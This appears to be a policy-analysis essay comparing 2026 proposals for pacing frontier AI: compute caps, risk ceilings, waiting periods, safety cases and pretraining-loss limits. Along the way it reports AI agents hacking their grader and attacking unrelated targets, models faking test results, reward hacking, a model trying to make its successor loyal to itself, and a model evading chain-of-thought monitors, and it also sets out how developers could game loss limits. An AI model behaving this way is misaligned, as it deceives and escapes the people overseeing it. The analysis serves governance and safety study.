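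Larsen and Dean estimate that a tighter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term means a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% divides capability compute by 4.4. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in 2025, its capability compute returns to the old level after about 13 months. This calculation leaves out a lot, including how much research speeds up as AI does more of it.

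Larsen and Dean aren't very confident in any one detail of their proposal. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and that governments should use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan S.

Moving compute from research to customers has some appeal within the industry. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested Meta might do this, but adds that a cynic would say Meta is better at releasing products than at making breakthroughs. A company that expected little from its research loses less when that research is capped.

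Because the 15% is a share, the amount of compute it permits grows with the company. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests several stopgaps, including limiting spending on compute for AI research to 10% of compute spending at the end of 2026, or to zero. A limit tied to 2026 wouldn't rise as the company bought more chips. Under a limit of zero, Larsen and Dean's way of counting would effectively ban coupled fixes, because a company couldn't use any compute on work that counts. Westover wants companies to continue alignment work that doesn't improve capability "too much". To permit that work under a limit of zero, a regulator would have to leave small spillovers uncounted.

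### A fix that uses three points of a 15-point budget

Suppose a company is allowed to spend 15% of its compute on capability for a year. If it spends all of this on ordinary capability research, its model gains 10 points on a capability index. Now suppose the company finds a coupled fix that needs 3 of the 15 percentage points. That leaves 12 for ordinary research, which by the square-root rule yields 8.9 index points. The fix has displaced about 1.1 index points of other progress.

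If the fix itself adds four index points, the company ends the year 12.9 points ahead, further than it would have been without the fix. If the fix adds only 0.2, the company ends the year 9.1 points ahead and has given up almost a point of progress for better alignment.

Whether it would do so depends on the alternatives. Suppose each index point is worth $100 million to the company, and each percentage point off the model's misbehaviour rate saves it $15 million by preventing embarrassing incidents. The coupled fix cuts misbehaviour from 8% to 2%, which saves $90 million.

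The company could instead use a weaker fix that adds nothing to capability and so doesn't count. It cuts misbehaviour only to 5%, which saves $45 million. It also needs 3% of the company's compute, but the company can take that from serving customers, where each percentage point earns $10 million. The weaker fix therefore costs $30 million and leaves the company $15 million better off.

The table shows what the more effective fix is worth, depending on how much capability it adds. Amounts are in millions of dollars. The company will fund only one of the two fixes.

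| Index points added | Counts as capability? | Cost of the compute | Value of added capability | Savings from better behaviour | Net value | Which fix the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 30 | 0 | 90 | 60 | More effective |
| 0.2 | Yes | 106 | 20 | 90 | 4 | Weaker |
| 1 | Yes | 106 | 100 | 90 | 84 | More effective |
| 4 | Yes | 106 | 400 | 90 | 384 | More effective |

The company chooses the weaker fix only when the better one would raise capability slightly, by up to about 0.3 index points. If the better fix adds no capability, it doesn't draw on the capability budget. If it adds a lot, the gain more than justifies its share of that budget. A fix that adds only a little has to draw on the budget without adding enough capability to justify it, so the model continues to misbehave 5% of the time instead of 2%.

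A pacing regulator would want nearly the opposite. The rule discourages the fix that adds 0.2 points, which is almost entirely an alignment improvement, while the company gladly goes ahead with the fix that adds four points and speeds up its progress. The problem would probably grow as the cap tightened, because each point of capability compute would become more valuable relative to compute for customers.

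The company's choice also depends on how much it loses when its model misbehaves. If each percentage point of misbehaviour cost it $19 million instead of $15 million, for example because it had to compensate people for more of the harm, it would choose the more effective fix in every row.

A developer could apply the fix that raises its model's score from 98 to 102 as long as the compute for the work fit within its capability budget. The rule would count that compute against the budget but not the four-point gain, so a fix that needed little compute could take the model past 100 while using almost none of the budget.

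### Ways to reduce the charge

A regulator could count only part of the compute used by mixed research. If the fix that adds 0.2 index points counts at half weight, it takes 1.5 percentage points from the capability budget and 1.5 from customers, at a total cost of about $66 million. Its net value rises to $44 million, and the company prefers it to the weaker fix.

But companies would have an incentive to seek half weight. If a company persuaded the auditor that all of its capability research also improved safety, a 15% budget would cover 30% of its compute, and research would run about 41% faster. Someone would also have to set the weights based on how much each project helps capability, and Westover and Sheffield expect experts to disagree about that.

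The regulator could set separate budgets, such as 12% for ordinary capability research and 3% for alignment work that also raises capability. Even if the company used the whole 3% for disguised capability research, it would do no more capability research than under the original cap. The fix that adds 0.2 points would no longer compete with ordinary research, but it would still compete with other mixed projects, and the company would tend to fund the ones that helped capability most. The AI Futures Project proposed a similarly low starting point for transparent safety compute. Under either proposal, officials would have to decide what qualifies as alignment work, which Larsen and Dean's rule mostly lets them avoid.

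Westover and Sheffield's fallback is to simplify the rule in the other direction by dropping the exclusion for narrow safety activities. Every alignment fix in the example would then use the capability budget. The weaker fix would lose the company $61 million, and even the more effective one would lose $16 million if it added no capability. The company would no longer have a reason to choose the weaker fix, but under a rule meant to be strict about capability, it would fund only fixes that raised capability by at least about 0.2 index points.

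Under the Institute for Progress's plan, which applies only past a risk threshold, government would encourage research that directly improves the safety of models. An alignment fix that also raises capability could therefore get support, whereas Larsen and Dean would count it as capability research. But companies would again have a reason to relabel capability research as safety research.

Others would restrict how companies use new models instead of how they use compute. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose idea inspired transparent safety compute, prefers to block the internal use of models judged too risky. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds a compute cap about as good as, or slightly better than, rules that allow only older or less capable models to do AI research. elifland and romeo would ideally use both, because the cap slows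 progress at once and the limits on models have more lasting benefits. With both in place, the compute used for a coupled fix would count toward the company's cap, and the company might also have to wait before the repaired model could help with research.

None of this limits a fix that takes little compute to develop and adds a lot of capability. Leicht would follow input limits with safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and then with limits on the speed of progress. Under a speed limit, the four points from 98 to 102 would count however little compute the fix had used.

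## September to December 2026: limits based on risk, safety cases and pretraining loss

Under a rule based on results, officials don't need to sort research into safety work and capability work. When a company makes an alignment fix, they can assess how dangerous its operations have become or how capable its models are. In the autumn of 2026, senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits that work partly this way. The AI Futures Project had outlined the most ambitious version in August.

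### A ceiling on monthly risk

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, several outside assessors estimate a company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period. They have to estimate the risk in advance because no one could learn from a permanent failure. The government takes a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and the company must keep that average below a ceiling.

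The group's figure of 1% a month comes from the example that Gan borrowed, in which the 18 months after AI fully automates coding carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed. The group supposes that risk limits could cut this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. If three companies each run a monthly risk *p* for 18 months, then

1 − (1 − *p*)^54 = 0.40

and *p* is 0.94%, compared with 2.5% at full speed. The group expects less risk early in the period and more later, so it would set the maximum somewhat above this average.

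This calculation assumes the period still lasts 18 months. If the limits stretched it to 30 months, three companies each running a risk of 1% a month would create a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the average risk per company would have to be about 0.57% a month.

Even 1% is a very loose standard, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. But the group thinks 1% might be extremely hard to achieve when each training run could produce a model more capable than anyone expected.

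One assessment would cover both effects of a coupled fix. Suppose the assessors put a company's risk at 1.2% a month, all of it from a model that scores 98 on a capability index and misbehaves in 8% of risky tasks. A fix cuts that rate to 2% and raises the score to 102. If each remaining failure is twice as dangerous, and people give the model half as much work again, the new risk is

1.2% × ¼ × 2 × 1.5 = 0.9%

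and the company is under the ceiling. But this assumes that the fix prevents dangerous failures as well as trivial ones. If it stops the model faking test results but leaves it just as likely to commit sabotage, the reduction to a quarter disappears and the risk is about 3.6%.

Assessors may well disagree about which of these is true. If two say 0.9% and the third says 3.6%, their equally weighted average is 1.8%, and the company is still over the ceiling. An average gives a lot of influence to the most worried assessor. That may be sensible when the harm is permanent, but it gives companies a strong reason to lobby over who the assessors are.

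The ceiling accounts for later models better than a test of only the repaired model does. If the fix lets a successor appear three months earlier, the successor's risk counts from the month it appears. Gains that leave the company are harder to account for. The AI Futures Project admits that short-term assessments may miss the danger from competitors who steal or copy a model. Such assessments may also give companies too little reason to fund alignment research that helps only in the long run.

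But the ceiling rewards fixes that other limits don't. The AI Futures Project expects companies to cooperate on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, because these would lower each company's assessed risk. A company would gain nothing from such a fix under a limit on capability or research compute.

A developer could apply the fix that takes its model from 98 to 102 if the company's total risk stayed below the ceiling afterward. A developer already over the ceiling might have to apply the fix, or reduce risk some other way, to keep using the model.

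### Amodei's first essay

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

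He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition between them makes this legally difficult.
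3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, and a White House accord on superintelligence later called for similar steps across the industry.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act for long on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that by 2026 models had come to provide a lot of evidence about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for alignment work. He says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

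It seems to follow that he wouldn't want a blanket ban on coupled fixes. His case for waiting until 2026 depends on some alignment research needing capable models, and companies can hardly learn from those models without sometimes improving them. But his plan also requires overall capability progress to slow. If most useful alignment research raised capability, companies would have to cut their other capability work further to compensate.

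### Legislative principles and a waiting period

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Under his outline, companies would assess the risk of a new frontier model when they begin training it and again when they begin using it internally. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

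He also proposes blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This rule looks well suited to a coupled fix, which improves both safety and capability, but someone would have to decide how much safety corresponds to four points of capability. A company might also present an alignment fix and an unrelated capability gain as a package. If the fix cut misbehaviour from 8% to 2%, for example, the company could argue that this justifies ten extra points of capability as easily as four.

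The speed limit is more specific. Amodei describes full recursive self-improvement as models building their successors without any human intervention or understanding. To keep companies well short of this, he suggests that a company that develops a model with "significantly greater capabilities" should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could extend the wait.

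Under this wording, the company could apply an alignment fix to the new model and sell the model during the wait, since the rule restricts only its use in developing other models. A fix would start a new wait only if it made the model significantly more capable, so a company would have less reason than under the nine-month rule to leave a model unfixed. But a company could also make a series of small fixes, each adding too little capability to start a new wait, and end up with a much more capable model working on its successor.

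Anthropic's own pledge is narrower. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The pledge exempts coupled fixes because it restricts research based on its purpose, regardless of its effect. Anthropic could use a new model on its first day to look for ways to prevent reward hacking, even if they would also improve the next coding model. Anthropic itself would judge what the research was aimed at, though embedded evaluators could check.

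Under the proposed law, the developer could raise its model from 98 to 102 and release it without waiting. But if four points counted as a significant gain, the developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve other models' capabilities.

Amodei would also keep AI companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. By making misbehaviour more expensive, this liability could affect companies' choices about coupled fixes under a cap on research compute. In the earlier example, a company chose the better of two alignment fixes once each percentage point of misbehaviour cost it $19 million instead of $15 million.

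### How much time the waiting periods would gain

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

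Parekh reports that Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this causes a delay of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström, a mathematician, is more critical of the 14-day wait. He had previously compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he changed the lower speed to 85. If the danger he has in mind is six model generations away, six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

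In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that careless developers could make the risks much worse. But he thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful developers can make the risks very small. If they can't, a rule that lets capability advance with each improvement in safety could approve a long series of steps that are too dangerous.

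### Westover's case against pacing by safety case

Westover criticises a kind of pacing in which a company must present a safety case before deploying a model. If outside auditors find the case unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has answered their concerns.

His first objection is that this acts too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work less well than expected. He also argues that even if a magic box could correctly predict whether deploying a model would do direct harm, relying on the box alone would be a mistake, because someone could steal the company's methods before it deployed anything. A promise to stop later is also less likely to persuade rivals than a costly slowdown now.

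Westover's second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to let development continue. He expects approval to become a formality, and he worries that regulators could favour some companies over others.

Events at Anthropic lend some support to this. In November, the company said in its stock market filing that it might soon meet its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted a METR investigation as showing that the company had already met it. If people who know the field well can disagree about a numerical definition, they will probably disagree more about whether a safety case is convincing.

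Coupled fixes make these judgements harder. A safety case can rest on the claim that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or on the claim that it behaves well. A fix that cuts misbehaviour and raises capability strengthens the second claim and weakens the first. If auditors give too much weight to the improved behaviour, they may approve a model that is more dangerous than the one before it. The improvement may also be misleading. Li and Zhao's defended agents did well on a standard benchmark, but another kind of attack usually succeeded against them.

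Parts of Westover's argument have good answers. The objection about deployment applies only to a narrow kind of safety case. Amodei wants risk assessments when training begins, and the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling covers everything a company does. A 0.1% ceiling would make a company slow down much earlier than a 1% ceiling, but it would do little about theft if assessors couldn't estimate what a thief would do.

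The lack of convincing safety cases isn't a reason to approve models without them. An auditor who took the standard seriously would reject those models, and the result would be the slowdown that Westover wants. His objection is a prediction that institutions will give in to pressure, which is plausible, since the companies have a great deal of money at stake. But other rules also need officials who can resist it. Lifland, who gave Westover feedback on his post, accepts that decisions to block models will be contested. He still thinks the government should have the power to block them, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks themselves.

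In August, the AI Futures Project made the reply that matters most for alignment fixes. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people, a cap on research compute slows the company down but lets it keep using the model. A regulator who required a safety case could make the company withdraw the model until it had a good remedy. A risk-based rule could also put more of the delay in the late stages, when the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable.

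None of this shows that auditors could do the job in 2026. Westover wants risk assessment to inform the pace and mainly objects to waiting for it. His stopgaps include barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. The AI Futures Project also recommended starting with simpler limits, so it and Westover disagree more about how soon anyone could run the best eventual system than about what that system would be.

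Under a safety-case rule, the developer could use the model at 102 only if auditors believed that the drop in misbehaviour outweighed the harm the model could now do. A strict auditor might also reject the model at 98, and the fix would then give the developer a better argument.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Capability is easier to measure than risk. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring capability by how well a model predicts new text, which companies already track. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that this should be a good guide to progress because most AI methods use an ability that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of text.

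A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining loss is

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th correct one. Perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

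OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code, which its models haven't seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki wants a gating rule, under which developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and don't cross one "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up.

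A limit on pretraining loss would catch improvements in algorithms that a limit on training compute misses. This matters because some recent gains have taken surprisingly little compute. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, many of them far fewer. His figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's models.

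In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and has grown by about 17% a year since.

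The figure of seven is less certain than the direction. Only some of the models came after the break, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the acceleration is real, companies could reach in months a series of fixed loss limits that would once have taken years.

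### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists them:

- Loss doesn't include capability gained in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.
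- Developers can change the number by changing how they set up training or format the test.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan gives figures for the first drawback. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's models show a larger gap:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
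|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to train any model with a pretraining loss below 0.89, they could have built o3, which scored 149, but not GPT-4.5, which scored 137. Mowshowitz similarly argues that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 with little improvement in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from training after pretraining.

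Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a clear link to practical tests, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. His limits would also use "other measurements". So he and Kaplan agree that loss isn't enough by itself and differ mainly in how much weight to give it.

### Fixes that a loss limit would spare

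Developers also make many of their alignment fixes during reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that it teaches models to write code and solve science problems as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. Because pretraining loss describes the model before this stage, penalising reward hacking or grading answers more carefully doesn't change the loss. A company that had reached the limit could keep making such fixes without asking anyone to classify them as safety work.

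It could also keep all the capability that came with them. For example, Wu and Tang's fix raised the number of problems solved during reinforcement learning. A loss limit wouldn't have registered that change, or any gain that had nothing to do with alignment.

This exemption would probably become more important over time. If companies couldn't improve their base models, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where models learn to hack rewards. The Qwen Team's argument that progress there depends on rebuilding the checks would then apply to a larger share of AI development. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to prevent reward hacking, which is good for alignment, but this work could also become one of their main ways of raising capability. They might neglect failures that don't limit performance.

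Fixes made during pretraining could fare worse. Suppose a developer replaces careless, error-filled code in the training text with better examples, and the model becomes both more honest about errors and better at predicting code. A developer already at the limit couldn't use the improved text without making the model worse in some other way, even though a fix with the same alignment benefit might be allowed at another stage of training. Other pretraining fixes might not have this problem. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to the training text, their model became slightly less capable, so a similar change might not lower loss on source code at all, in which case a limit would allow it.

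Pachocki's condition lets a developer cross a limit once it reaches a milestone in people's ability to understand and monitor AI. This avoids a deadlock because the developer doesn't have to prove that the next model already behaves well. It can study the models it has and repair them with reinforcement learning until it reaches the milestone. But some repairs could make the milestone harder to reach by making models harder to monitor. OpenAI's Astra was flagged less often for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, but it was also better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read.

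### Gaming and stored-up progress

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which companies stop lowering pretraining loss for at least a few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing, such as the compute caps Larsen and Dean proposed.

One of their worries is gaming. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to some correct tokens, which makes its loss infinite. Any auditor would notice that, but subtler tricks would be harder to spot. Suppose a symbol makes up one in 200 tokens of the test text, and a company trains its model to give it a probability of one in a million instead of one half. Loss rises by

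0.005 × log(500,000) ≈ 0.066

which would hide about five months of progress at the 2026 rate. The company might restore the symbol with a little extra training after the test. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to look for hidden abilities with a training pass of their own, but it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick or an honest design choice.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that companies discover but can't yet use. If research continues at the 2026 rate for eight months while companies respect a limit, they build up a possible drop in loss of about 0.1, nearly as much as five years produced at the earlier rate. A company that broke the rule, or someone who stole the research, could use much of it at once. Lorica (2026) also warns, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that companies may use the waiting time to find better training methods.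 Larsen and colleagues concede that most ways of slowing AI cause a similar buildup, and delay can still be worthwhile. They would add a limit on research into better pretraining algorithms.

That addition would bring back the problem of classification, because someone would have to decide whether research on cleaner training text was alignment work or research into better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think that without the addition, existing base models may be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably go on to build more capable systems despite the limit.

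Anthropic's alternative uses several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies. The companies' losses aren't directly comparable because each company tests on its own code. The measures would need to cover unreleased models. Anthropic's internal model from November had a much lower loss than its earlier models and a clearly higher capability score than the best model it had released.

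These measures could move in different directions after a coupled fix. A model that stopped faking results might be easier to monitor but score higher on overall capability, and researchers might hand it more of their work. If each measure had its own fixed limit, the limit on capability could block the fix even though monitoring had improved. If companies could offset one measure against another, they would need an agreed rate of exchange, and setting it would take much the same judgement that a risk assessor has to make.

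A limit on pretraining loss would let the developer make the fix with reinforcement learning, raising its model's capability score from 98 to 102, but it would also let the developer use that method to raise the score to 120. Under Anthropic's broader set of measures, the capability score would include the four-point gain, so the developer could make the fix only if the limit left room for the gain or gave credit for better behaviour.
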